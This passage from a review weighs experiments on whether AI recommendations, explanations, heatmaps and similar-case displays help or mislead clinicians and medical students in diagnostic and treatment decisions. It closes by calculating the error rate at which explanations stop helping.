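Much of the optimism about explanation-only support goes back to experiments with laypeople on nutrition. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) showed participants pairs of meals and asked which contained more fat, protein, fibre or carbohydrate. The answer to each question depended on one fact, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat. Each fact came up in three different questions. Participants answered the first without help, to test what they already knew, and the second with or without help. They answered the third without help, to test whether they had learned the fact.

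Gajos and Mamykina ran three experiments, each comparing a different form of AI help with two conditions without AI. In one condition, participants learned only whether their answer was right. In the other, they also read the explanation after answering. The scores below are the share of the possible improvement that participants achieved, so someone who rises from 50% to 75% correct scores 0.5.

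| AI help | People | Score with AI help | Score without AI | Learning after AI help | Learning after right/wrong feedback | Learning after feedback with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 251 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation | 268 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation only | 221 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

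("Without AI" here means right/wrong feedback only.)

People gave better answers with any of the three forms of help, but they knew more afterwards only if they had seen the explanation alone. When the same explanation came with a recommendation, they learned no more from it than from being told "correct" or "not quite". Gajos and Mamykina repeated the third experiment with new participants and got the same result. They infer that people process an explanation properly only when they need it to reach an answer.

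The inference is plausible, but no experiment compared all three forms of help, so we can't conclude from the scores of 0.42 for explanation-only support and 0.34 for a recommendation with explanation that the former produced better decisions. The screens also directed attention differently, with green arrows pointing to the explanation in the third experiment and to the correct answer in the other two. People who enjoy effortful thinking learned more from the explanation alone than people who don't (0.39 against 0.26).

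A bigger limitation for clinical use is that the simulated AI was always right, so participants had no AI errors to catch. The task also made it unusually easy to work out the answer from an explanation alone. If participants were asked which meal had more fat and read that avocados are a significant source of fat, they only had to identify the meal with avocado.

### Why hiding a prediction can make its explanation useless

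Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, compared both forms of explanation-only support with a recommendation in a single experiment. They gave 302 laypeople six facts about each of 12 houses, such as its age and location, and asked them to judge whether it had sold for a low, medium or high price. The model was right about six of the houses and wrong about the other six.

The explanations used weight of evidence, a measure of how strongly a fact $x$ supports a hypothesis $h$:

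$$\text{woe}(h \mid x) = \log \frac{P(x \mid h)}{P(x \mid \text{not } h)}$$

If 60% of high-priced houses had a fireplace and 20% of the others did, a fireplace would be three times as common among high-priced houses. Its weight would be log 3, or about 1.1, in favour of a high price. A fact equally common in both groups has a weight of zero, and one that is rarer among high-priced houses has a negative weight.

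One group saw the model's prediction with the evidence for it. A second saw the same evidence without the prediction. A third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, also without a prediction, as in evaluative AI.

| | Prediction with its evidence | Evidence for the hidden prediction | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was right | 82.2% | 58.8% | 75.6% |
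| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Difference, in percentage points | 8.3 | 4.5 | 22.3 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |

Le and colleagues report the second row as overreliance and the complement of the first as underreliance. Hiding the prediction cut overreliance by about 20 points but raised underreliance from 17.8% to 41.3%. People who saw evidence for a hidden prediction agreed with the model less often, whether it was right or wrong. The third row, the difference between the first two, shows that they agreed hardly more often when it was right than when it was wrong. They had mostly stopped using the model and were no better at judging it.

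Evidence on all three prices worked much better. It reduced agreement with wrong predictions just as much, but reduced agreement with right ones by less than 7 points. The Brier score, which penalises confident mistakes, was also slightly but significantly better than in either other group. All three groups took roughly 18 minutes, so the extra evidence did not slow people down.

A separate group of 95 people explained their choices in writing, and their answers suggest why hiding the prediction worked so badly. People found the evidence hard to interpret without knowing which price it referred to, and relied on what they already believed about houses. Le and colleagues suggest that the nutrition experiment avoided this problem because its explanations led directly to the answer. Explaining a prediction without showing it may therefore be the worst way to design an explanation-only display,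 at least when the explanation consists of feature weights.

These results can't be assumed to apply to clinicians without further testing. Doctors know far more about disease than most people know about house prices in Ames, Iowa, where the data came from, so they might well recognise which diagnosis a set of findings supports. Half of the model's predictions were also wrong, which gives an advantage to any display that makes people follow the model less.

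The same researchers have since applied the idea to skin cancer in *Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024). Users of their web tool upload a magnified image of a lesion, choose one of seven diagnoses and see which features of the image count for or against it. One version names the features, for example "irregular pigmentation". The other numbers them and shows five example images of each, so the user has to work out what "Feature 3" is. The researchers report that the underlying models classify lesions about as well as ordinary image classifiers, but they did not test the tool with clinicians.

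### Trauma teams with and without a recommendation

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to making the same comparison in clinicians. The participants were 35 clinicians who treat severe injuries, from six US hospital systems. Twenty were in surgery, ten in emergency medicine and five in critical care, and 22 were still in training. The researchers drew the 12 vignettes from the records of injured children treated at one hospital, and chose cases that looked hard to judge.

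In each vignette, clinicians heard a recording of about 90 seconds that gave the ambulance crew's report and then the examination findings. They had until 30 seconds after it ended to say whether the child needed a blood transfusion and whether the child needed neurosurgery. Each clinician completed three vignettes without AI, three with an information display and six with the information display plus recommendations. The experimenters dropped one participant's decisions because of technical problems, which left 816 decisions (34 clinicians, 12 vignettes each and two decisions per vignette).

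The information display filled up as the voice spoke. It showed the vital signs and relevant injuries, marked abnormal values and used colour to show which were getting worse. In the vignettes with recommendations, the same display added a risk estimate and a recommendation for each of the two treatments after the voice stopped. The experimenters simulated the AI so that, for each clinician, nine of the 12 recommendations were right and three were wrong. They told the clinicians that the AI could make mistakes, but not how often.

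| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision (95% interval) | P |
|---|---|---|
| Information alone against no AI | 1.26 (0.79 to 1.98) | 0.33 |
| Information and recommendation against no AI | 1.80 (1.21 to 2.70) | 0.01 |
| Information and recommendation against information alone | 1.44 (0.96 to 2.14) | 0.15 |

An odds ratio of 1.80 means that the odds of a correct decision (right decisions divided by wrong ones) were 1.8 times as high. Clinicians were right about 56% of the time without AI and roughly 64% of the time with information and recommendations. Neither kind of support changed how long they took.

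The results suggest that adding a recommendation to the information helps, but the evidence is too weak to establish this or to treat the two modes as equal. Only the last row compares them directly, and its interval runs from no difference to more than double the odds. The P value of 0.15 includes a correction for making three comparisons, and without that correction it would be about 0.075. The information display was also less likely to show a benefit over no AI, because clinicians made only 204 decisions with it, against 408 with recommendations.

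### Most answers came before the recommendation

In about half of the decisions, the trauma clinicians chose a first answer after hearing the ambulance report and the vital signs, before any of the examination findings. They changed their first answer in only 89 of the 816 decisions. This limited the effect that a recommendation at the end could have. In 134 of the 408 decisions that were due to get a recommendation, the clinician had answered and moved on to the next vignette before it appeared. In about 194 more, the clinician had already chosen an answer and didn't change it. So about 80% of the final answers in the recommendation vignettes were chosen before the recommendation appeared.

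This timing makes the advantage of recommendations hard to explain. The two AI displays were identical while the voice was speaking, yet the final answers clinicians chose then were right 64% of the time in vignettes that would later show a recommendation and 55% of the time in those that would not. Among answers chosen after the voice stopped, when only one group of vignettes showed a recommendation, the figures were 68% and 65%. Most of the difference in accuracy therefore seems to have arisen before the recommendations were visible.

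Part of the early gap comes from how early answers were counted. When a recommendation led a clinician to correct an early mistake, that mistake was no longer counted among the early answers, which made the rest look better. But clinicians made only 16 such corrections, and adding the original mistakes back lowers the 64% to about 61%. The rest of the gap could be due to chance or an uneven mix of vignettes. Clinicians may also have listened differently once they knew a recommendation was coming, although nothing in the data tests that.

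When clinicians saw a recommendation after they had already answered, they rarely changed their answer. In about 66 decisions, they were wrong at first and then saw a correct recommendation. They switched in 15 of these, a relative AI reliance of roughly 23%. (This figure is approximate because the published breakdown doesn't account for three wrong answers.) In 31 decisions, they were right at first and then saw a wrong recommendation. They kept the right answer in 29 of these, so overreliance was about 6%. Whether the recommendation was right or wrong, the trauma clinicians were far less likely to switch than the ear specialists and residents, who had no time limit. Because most of the recommendations were right, keeping their first answers lost the trauma clinicians more correct answers than it saved.

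Mastrianni and colleagues also compared correct with incorrect recommendations and found no significant effect on accuracy (P = 0.47). This doesn't mean that clinicians were immune to bad advice, because the test included decisions in which nobody saw the recommendation. When the recommendation did appear, clinicians were right in 132 of 203 decisions (65%) if it was correct and in 36 of 71 (51%) if it was wrong. That gap is hard to interpret because the experimenters placed the wrong recommendations on borderline treatments, which clinicians got wrong more often anyway. Only 12 first answers came after a wrong recommendation had appeared, and six of those followed it.

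### Borderline cases

A decision counted as borderline when a separate statistical model estimated the child's risk of needing the treatment to be in or near its middle range. This measures the model's uncertainty rather than how often clinicians err, but the odds of a correct decision were also almost six times as high when the case was not borderline.

Of the 816 decisions, 510 were borderline. For these, information with a recommendation raised the odds of a correct decision to 2.23 times those without AI (1.29 to 3.87). No other difference between the modes was significant. Recommendations may help more when a case is unclear, since this estimate is higher than the 1.80 for all decisions, but the intervals overlap heavily, and Mastrianni and colleagues did not test whether the benefit was larger for borderline decisions than for the rest. The doubt about timing also applies here, because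 the analysis includes recommendations that clinicians never saw.

### Was the information display a fair test of explanation-only support?

The display gathered facts that the clinician was already hearing and marked the abnormal ones, but it did not present them as reasons for or against a transfusion. Mastrianni and colleagues had sketched a layout closer to Miller's idea, with findings for an intervention on one side and findings against it on the other. Several of the nine emergency physicians they interviewed preferred a layout that highlighted abnormal values and changes over time, and the tested display followed that preference. The researchers note that they evaluated only one type of information synthesis and that another might prompt more reflection and make recommendations unnecessary.

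The setting was also very different from the one Miller had in mind, because he excludes decisions made in a hurry and these clinicians had two minutes. Someone who decides after 40 seconds has no time to examine a second hypothesis. A weak result for organised facts under time pressure is therefore a poor guide to whether showing evidence for and against each diagnosis would help in a clinic where the doctor has time to think.

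Clinicians' comments are consistent with each part of the display playing a more modest role. Eighteen said they had considered the recommendations, mostly as a check on an answer they already had. One emergency physician wrote that "It forces me to stop and think", even when the AI is wrong. A display that gives only facts offers no answer to disagree with, so it can't prompt clinicians to reconsider in this way. Twelve others ignored the recommendations, some because they knew nothing about how the system had been trained.

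### Similar past cases

Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) tested a display called 2-Factor Retrieval in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*. It shows the clinician the AI's diagnosis of a chest X-ray beside four X-rays from past cases in which physicians have confirmed the same disease. If the patient's X-ray doesn't resemble the four, the clinician has a reason to doubt the AI.

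Solomon and colleagues had 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists, diagnose 12 X-rays each. Three came without AI, three with the AI's diagnosis alone, three with a heatmap available and three with the similar images. The AI was right on two-thirds of the X-rays.

| Display | Physicians' accuracy, AI right | Physicians' accuracy, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| Diagnosis alone | 64% | 27% |
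| Diagnosis and heatmap | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis and similar images | 69% | 27% |

Accuracy with the similar images was 70% on the X-rays that the AI got right. The paper describes this as the highest overall accuracy, but over all the X-rays, accuracy works out at about 55% with the similar images and 52% with the diagnosis alone. The intervals around these estimates extend about 12 points on either side, so the 3-point gap is little evidence of a difference.

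There is no sign that the similar images helped physicians catch the AI's mistakes, as they were meant to. On the X-rays the AI got wrong, physicians were equally accurate with and without the images. As in the skin disease experiment, accuracy was too low to show how many physicians followed the AI. Among answers physicians had little confidence in, about 30% were right with the similar images, compared with 15% with the diagnosis alone. But the display may have changed which answers physicians felt unsure about, and there must have been few low-confidence answers, because each physician saw only three X-rays per display.

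2-Factor Retrieval is a recommendation with explanation, since the AI's diagnosis stays on the screen. Even without the diagnosis, the four images would amount to a recommendation because they all show the same disease. An explanation-only version would have to retrieve the X-rays most like the patient's, whatever their diagnoses. If it retrieved two cases of fluid around the lung and two of an enlarged heart, the physician could weigh one diagnosis against the other.

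### When does an explanation give the answer away?

An explanation can reveal the recommendation that the display hides. Le and colleagues' house-price model started with the three prices equally likely, so it predicted the price with the largest total weight. Anyone who added up the feature weights for each price could work out the prediction. The trauma display required no addition, because a screen full of worsening vital signs already suggests a transfusion.

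A ranked list reveals even more about which diagnosis the system favors. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (2026) allows an evaluative system to rank possible diagnoses, and treats the ranking as the system's preference rather than a decision. A busy clinician is unlikely to make that distinction. The radiologists who saw GPT-4's ranked list usually adopted its first entry even when it was wrong. Miller's version reveals less because it highlights a few plausible diagnoses without ranking them, but it still suggests which diagnoses to ignore. If the true diagnosis is among the four that the software filtered out, the clinician may never consider it.

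An explanation that reveals the AI's answer still serves its purpose if the clinician can infer that answer only by reading the evidence and working out what it implies. But if the answer is visible at a glance, as with the longest bar in a chart or the first item in a list, the clinician can accept it as easily as a printed recommendation.

Experimenters could measure leakage directly by asking one group of clinicians to guess the AI's answer from the case alone and another to guess it from the case and the explanation. The more accurate the second group was compared with the first, the more the explanation would have revealed. Le and colleagues came close to measuring this. Averaged over right and wrong predictions, people agreed with the model 78% of the time when they saw its prediction, 64% when they saw evidence on all three prices and 56% when they saw evidence for the hidden prediction.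 Random guessing would give 33%, but no group judged the houses without AI, so the results can't separate what people inferred from what they would have answered anyway.

### What if the hidden prediction is wrong?

People who see only an explanation have no recommendation to follow, so researchers measure their overreliance by how often they reach the same wrong answer as the model. Some of them would have made the same mistake without the explanation, so the 54% overreliance rate in Le and colleagues' experiment overstates the harm the explanation did.

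How far a wrong prediction can mislead people depends on where the evidence comes from. An explanation of a hidden prediction gives reasons for that prediction, so if the prediction is wrong, people see a one-sided case for a wrong answer. Evaluative AI also shows evidence about the other options, but the same model usually computes all the weights, so whatever made its prediction wrong also distorts them. Le and colleagues call the result deceptive evidence. For one house, all the evidence about a medium price was favourable and there was strong evidence against a high one. Every participant chose medium, but the house had sold for a high price. Hiding the prediction did not protect participants in that case, because the evidence was as persuasive as the prediction would have been.

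The trauma display, by contrast, reported blood pressure and injuries that someone had measured or seen, so a mistaken recommendation about transfusion would not have changed those facts. Such a display can still record a value wrongly, highlight the wrong finding or leave one out, and clinicians may be less alert to these errors. They worried about bias in the recommendations, but one surgical resident expected the information to be "pretty objective", and only a few others questioned it. Omissions are especially hard to notice. The display listed what the team had found but not what the team still had to check, and Mastrianni and colleagues suggest adding the unchecked items so that clinicians can see when it is too early to decide.

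## What does an explanation do when the recommendation is wrong?

In most experiments that analysed right and wrong recommendations separately, written explanations made people more likely to choose the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. The clearest evidence comes from medical students. Results from qualified clinicians are more mixed, partly because the experiments used different types of explanation.

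### Medical students choosing a medicine

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, tested 257 students in the fourth to sixth years of medical school in Wuhan. Each student worked through 15 written cases from a test bank used in Chinese medical examinations. For each case, the student divided 100% among five possible medicines, read the AI's advice and then divided it again. Students earned the most money by giving honest estimates. ChatGPT-4o generated the advice, which was right in 73% of cases. Students drew cards to join one of four groups. Two groups saw a single recommendation and two saw probabilities, and in each pair one group also read a written explanation.

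Accuracy in this experiment means the average probability that students placed on the right medicine, not the share of right choices. When the AI was right, explanations raised it from 87.4% to 93.7%. When the AI was wrong, they lowered it from 14.3% to 9.4%. The gain of 6.3 points and the loss of 4.9 points leave a net gain of 3.3, because the AI was right nearly three times as often as it was wrong. (An earlier version of the paper, *AI Transparency Paradox*, gives 4.3 and 4.6 points for the same number of students and decisions, so the sizes presumably depend on the analysis.)

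The students' first choices show more clearly whom the explanations affected.

| First choice | AI's advice | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| wrong | right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| right | wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| wrong | wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

In the two middle rows, the student and the AI disagreed and one of them was right. The explanation shifted students about 14 points toward the AI in both rows, so it harmed students who had been right about as much as it helped those who had been wrong. It helped overall because the AI was right in most of these disagreements. The published averages imply that the student was wrong and the AI right in roughly 28% of decisions, and that the reverse was true in about 8%.

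They also imply that students had first chosen the right medicine in about 60% of the cases the AI got right, but in only about a third of those it got wrong. After a wrong recommendation without reasons, students placed 14.3% on the right medicine. So the recommendation alone probably caused most of the harm, and the explanation added to it.

Khanna and colleagues also report that capable but unsure students lost the most when the AI was wrong, falling from 22.4% to 10.0%. This finding is weak because explanations of wrong advice did not do significantly more harm to capable students than to others.

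### How reasons add weight to a recommendation

Khanna and colleagues explain the effect with Bayes' rule, which gives the probability a person should assign to a claim after seeing new evidence. Let $p$ be the probability a student gives to a medicine before the AI recommends it, and $\mu$ the AI's accuracy. If the AI, when wrong, is equally likely to name any of the four wrong medicines, the student's new probability should be

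$$\pi = \frac{p\,\mu}{p\,\mu + (1-p)\,\frac{1-\mu}{4}}$$

With an AI that is 73% accurate, a student who had given the medicine 30% should move to 82%.

In this account, an explanation shouldn't change the result. A language model argues for whatever answer it has reached, and argues as fluently for a wrong answer as for a right one, so the fluency is no evidence that the answer is right. Readers treat it as evidence anyway and give the recommendation extra weight:

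$$\pi_E = \frac{p\,\mu\,e^{\lambda q}}{p\,\mu\,e^{\lambda q} + (1-p)\,\frac{1-\mu}{4}}$$

Here $q$ is how good the explanation seems to the reader and $\lambda$ is how easily a good explanation sways them. If the factor $e^{\lambda q}$ is 2, the student in the example moves to 90% instead of 82%. Without an explanation, that move would make sense only if the AI were about 84% accurate.

Khanna and colleagues used the first formula in reverse to calculate the implied accuracy of each change of mind, meaning how accurate the AI would need to be for the change to be rational. (In one example, they say that a move from 30% to 85% implies an accuracy of about 85%, but their formula gives 77%.) When the recommendation was right, the implied accuracy averaged 83.9% without an explanation and 88.2% with one. When it was wrong, the averages were 75.8% without an explanation and 79.2% with one.

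The abstract reports that students treated explained AI as 15.2 points more accurate than it was, a result based on the 88.2% figure. But students already overrated the AI by 10.9 points when it gave a right recommendation without an explanation, so the explanation accounts for only about 4 of the 15 points. The measure also counts some good judgement as overreliance, because a student who recognises the right medicine when it is named has a sound reason to move further towards it than the formula allows. That may be why implied accuracy was higher for right recommendations than for wrong ones in both conditions.

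Their evidence that explanations damaged students' ability to tell good advice from bad has a similar weakness. Students changed their probabilities more when they read an explanation, and the increase was larger when the advice was wrong. But students disagree with wrong advice more often, and those who already agree with the AI have little to change. The near-equal shifts of 14 points are better evidence because they come only from students whose first choice differed from the AI's.

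Students were more confident after wrong advice when it came with an explanation. Khanna and colleagues measured confidence on a scale from 0.2, when a student gives all five medicines the same probability, to 1, when the student puts all the probability on one. After wrong advice, confidence averaged 0.840 without an explanation and 0.886 with one, which is nearly as high as after correct advice without an explanation (0.890).

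The argument depends heavily on the assumption that explanations seem equally good whether the AI is right or wrong, but a reader may check the explanation against the case. If it mentions a symptom the patient doesn't have, or overlooks an allergy, the reader learns something they couldn't have learned from the recommendation alone. The results suggest that these students rarely benefited from such checks, but don't rule out that other readers could.

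### Do probabilities make people more careful?

Khanna and colleagues concluded that showing the AI's uncertainty increased the harm from explanations, though they had expected it to reduce that harm. Such a display might give 70% for B and 30% for A, instead of just "B".

| Format | AI right, no explanation | AI right, explanation | AI wrong, no explanation | AI wrong, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
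| Single recommendation | 89.0% | 95.6% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| Probabilities | 85.7% | 91.7% | 18.2% | 11.6% |

When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered students' accuracy by 6.6 points if it gave probabilities and by 3.1 points if it gave a single recommendation. Only the larger drop was significant. Khanna and colleagues describe the harm as more than doubled, but the 3.5-point difference between the drops has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, based on their standard errors. The students given probabilities also had higher accuracy without explanations, so the relative drops were closer, at 36% and 30%.

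Students who saw probabilities and an explanation were still more accurate when the AI was wrong than students who saw a single recommendation and an explanation (11.6% against 7.3%). But they were less accurate when the AI was right, which it usually was, so they did slightly worse overall. The result shows that adding an explanation removes much of the caution that probabilities produce, not that probabilities backfire.

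Part of that caution may have come from extra information. Under the theory, the two formats are equivalent, but this is true only if the AI divides the remaining probability evenly among the other medicines. In the example above, all of it goes to A. This suggests that if B is wrong, A may well be right, and a student who saw only "B" would not have that hint.

### Beginners and misleading explanations

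In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied 111 students who had not yet begun their main hospital placements. They randomly assigned 37 students each to receive no explanations, correct explanations or misleading ones. Every student answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. The misleading explanations matched the correct ones in length and format, and often used true premises to support a false conclusion.

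*Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy* (Solan, 2026) reports that students were right 21% of the time without an explanation, 23% with correct ones and 9% with misleading ones. Teng and colleagues conclude that misinformation does more harm than correct guidance does good. On a three-point scale, students' average confidence was 1.42 without an explanation and about the same with either kind, at 1.90 and 1.92. Students with misleading explanations were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

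The drop from 21% to 9% in the trial combines the effect of a wrong answer with the effect of the explanation for it. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) describes the control group as having no help from a language model, so the trial doesn't separate the two effects. In the Wuhan experiment, most of the harm seems to have come from the wrong answer.

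The small benefit of correct explanations is also puzzling. In the misleading group, 70% of the errors were the wrong option that the text promoted, or about 64% of all answers. Students in the control group chose that option about 20% of the time. If the correct explanations had pointed to the right option just as plainly, students who followed the text this often would have been right far more than 23% of the time. So the two kinds of text probably differed in how directly they led to an answer, as well as in whether they were true. This casts doubt on the claimed asymmetry, but not on the finding that beginners follow a plausible false argument.

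These students also had little knowledge to help them resist, since an accuracy of 21% is about what guessing would achieve on questions with five options. The effect also varied a good deal between questions. Where it was strongest, 82% of students chose the promoted option, compared with 18% of the control group. Where it was weaker, 42% chose it, compared with 23% of the control group.

### Qualified clinicians and wrong advice

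Clinicians with more knowledge might be harder to mislead. Columbia DBMI's article on the skin disease experiment describes expertise as a firewall, but the primary care physicians in the experiment were right so rarely without AI that their accuracy could hardly have fallen.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) provides a better test because its participants started from a much higher level. In the experiment, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read vignettes of patients with acute breathing failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. They saw some predictions from an ordinary AI model and others from a deliberately biased one, which might, for example, predict pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. The experimenters randomly assigned clinicians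 to see the predictions with or without heatmaps.

| AI model | Change in accuracy, prediction alone | Change in accuracy, prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The changes are in percentage points from clinicians' accuracy without AI, which was 73.0%. The biased model made clinicians substantially less accurate, and the heatmaps hardly helped. When using the biased model, clinicians were 2.3 points more accurate with heatmaps than without them, but the confidence interval runs from 2.7 points less accurate to 7.2 points more.

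That interval also excludes a loss as large as the 4.9 points in Wuhan. The measures of accuracy differ, so the comparison is rough, but heatmaps don't seem to have misled these clinicians the way written arguments misled the students. The clinicians' experience or the type of explanation could account for the difference.

Some results suggest that the type of explanation matters. *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short* (2024) reports an experiment in which optometrists agreed with a wrong recommendation 92% of the time when they saw feature weights and 77% of the time when they saw no explanation (P = 0.02). Each group saw only one wrong recommendation in five cases, so the particular patient may explain some of the difference.

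Citations may have a similar effect. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) looked at questions on which physicians and a language model had given different answers. Without a citation that they judged to support the model's answer, physicians switched to that answer 34% of the time when it was right and 8% of the time when it was wrong. With a supporting citation, they switched 77% and 65% of the time.

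A citation should be a good kind of reason, since the physician can read the source. But these figures don't prove that citations caused the switching, because the physicians themselves judged which sources supported the answer. Someone already persuaded by an answer is more likely to see support for it.

In *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, Hudes describes a 2026 preprint, not yet peer-reviewed, that found the largest effect of harmful advice. The study gave 225 physicians written cases from neurological intensive care, along with AI advice. Physicians made a harmful decision 49.4% of the time when the experimenters had steered the advice towards a harmful choice, and 2.0% of the time when the advice had not been steered. Only two physicians detected the manipulation. Hudes doesn't mention whether the advice included reasons, so the effect can't be attributed to explanations.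 The study does show that clinical training alone is a weak defence against advice designed to mislead.

### True reasons for a wrong answer

An explanation of a wrong recommendation can be entirely true. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) is unusual in measuring the correctness of explanations and recommendations separately. The study recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists, and its main results pool the two groups.

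Each participant judged 80 X-rays. For each X-ray, the AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and it was right 70% of the time. The suggestion appeared alone, with a heatmap, with a written explanation or with both, for 20 X-rays each. Participants answered that the finding was absent, maybe present or definitely present, so their accuracy on wrong suggestions is how often they rejected them.

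Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was clinically true. Kayser and colleagues then split the explanations at the midpoint of the ratings and named the four combinations of a correct or incorrect recommendation with a higher- or lower-rated explanation.

| | AI wrong | AI right |
|---|---|---|
| Less correct explanation | revealing | confusing |
| More correct explanation | misleading | convincing |

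Across all the X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the displays. When the suggestion was wrong, however, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with text alone than with a heatmap alone, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. Text was most harmful when it was largely true. Participants were then 10.1 points more likely to accept a wrong suggestion than with no explanation.

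In one case, the AI wrongly suggested alveolar haemorrhage (bleeding into the air sacs of the lungs), and the radiologists rated its explanation highly. Several lung diseases produce the same kind of cloudy patches on an X-ray, so a doctor who checks a description of the patches against the image may find it accurate and become more convinced of the wrong diagnosis.

When the AI's suggestion was right but its explanation was poor, participants were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with heatmaps, because poor text was less likely to make them reject the suggestion. The same tendency to agree made them less accurate when the AI was wrong.

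Heatmaps and text worked best together. When a good explanation accompanied a correct suggestion, or a poor explanation accompanied a wrong one, participants who saw both a heatmap and text were 6.3 points more accurate than those who saw neither. Perhaps the heatmap let them quickly check the text by showing whether the model had used the area the text described. These results are fairly uncertain because the P values were not adjusted for the number of comparisons.

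Wrong suggestions in this experiment generally came with much less accurate explanations than right ones. The explanations therefore contained a clue to the AI's errors, whereas Khanna and colleagues assume in their model that good and bad advice look equally well supported. Participants seem to have used this clue more with a heatmap than with text alone. Yet they ranked the text display highest and thought the model with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the same classifier made the suggestions in both.

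### What a clinician needs to catch an error

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, set out the theory behind the claim that explanations expose errors. A person who knows why the AI made a suggestion can "debug" it, much as a programmer looks for the faulty step in a program. For that to work, a clinician needs several things:

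- an explanation that looks different when the AI is wrong
- something to check it against, such as the scan, the patient's records or the cited source
- enough knowledge to notice a false reason, or to see that true reasons also fit another diagnosis
- the time and inclination to check

The table compares what the experiments supplied with what happened when the AI was wrong.

| Experiment | Clue in the explanation | What readers could check it against | Result, compared with no explanation |
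|---|---|---|---|
| Khanna and colleagues | not established | the written case | 4.9 points less accurate |
| Jabbour and colleagues | heatmaps of a biased model | the X-ray | 2.3 points more accurate, not significant |
| Kayser and colleagues, largely true text | little or none | the X-ray | 10.1 points more likely to accept the error |
| Spitzer and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning | errors in some of the reasoning | the scans and case description | no better at rejecting the error |

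Participants in all four experiments had something to check against, so a lack of it can't explain the poor results. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment also had the necessary knowledge, but their results support the claim only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the ranked list of diagnoses, not with the diagnosis alone.

Solomon and colleagues cite a survey by Fok and Weld which found that explanations mostly do not make people and AI perform better together than either does alone, unless the explanations help people verify the answer. The explanation in the haemorrhage case did not meet this condition, because doctors could verify the explanation but not the answer. To catch the error, they would have needed evidence favouring another diagnosis, which Miller's evaluative AI would add.

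Attention is the other likely weak point. Nagendran and colleagues observed 19 intensive care physicians in a simulation suite, with a mannequin as the patient and an experimenter as the nurse. The physicians chose doses of intravenous fluid and of noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw the AI's recommended doses, some of which were unsafe, beside four explanations, and could change their own doses. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where they looked.

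The physicians looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) against 704 when it was safe. The explanations averaged 94 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Nagendran and colleagues attribute the extra attention almost entirely to the recommendation. But if those averages are per explanation, the four explanations together account for about 76 of the 258 extra fixations, or nearly 30%. With 19 physicians, the experiment was too small to rule out a real increase in attention to the explanations.

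The physicians noticed that something was wrong, but they may have noticed it from the dose itself, since an experienced doctor can see that a dose is far too high without a list of feature weights. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether the explanations helped anyone reject unsafe advice. The physicians rated the explanations as useful, 3.2 out of 4 on average, but the ratings were unrelated to how much they had looked at the explanations.

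A clinician who catches the AI's error still has to find the right answer. In Wuhan, students who were wrong at first and then received wrong advice put less than 5% on the right medicine, with or without an explanation. A reason to doubt the AI would have helped these students only if it also led them to reconsider their own choice.

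## How does the comparison change as the AI errs more often?

Explanations helped the students in Wuhan on balance because the AI was usually right. With a less accurate AI, the same explanations would have helped less, and at some error rate they would have done harm. That rate is easy to calculate if students respond to each piece of advice in the same way however often the AI errs, but it is harder to establish whether people do respond that way.

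### The break-even error rate

Suppose an explanation adds $g$ percentage points to accuracy when the AI is right and costs $h$ points when it is wrong. If the AI is wrong in a share $e$ of cases, the explanation's net effect is

$$(1-e)\,g - e\,h$$

which is zero at

$$e^* = \frac{g}{g+h}$$

Below this break-even rate the explanation helps on average, and above it the recommendation alone is better. Khanna and colleagues found that explanations added 6.3 points when the AI was right and subtracted 4.9 when it was wrong. At their AI's error rate of 27%, the net effect is 0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9, or 3.3 points, and it reaches zero at an error rate of 6.3/11.2, or about 56%. Few hospitals would want an AI with that error rate, with or without explanations, because it would be right in 44% of cases, while the students scored 61.7% by themselves on ten similar questions before the experiment.

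The average hides large differences between students, though. For those who were capable but unsure, explanations added 3.6 points when the AI was right and cost 12.4 when it was wrong. Their break-even rate is about 22.5%, so at 27% the explanations did them slightly more harm than good. For weak students who were sure of themselves, the gain was about four times the loss, and the break-even rate is about 80%. (The contrast is statistically weak.)

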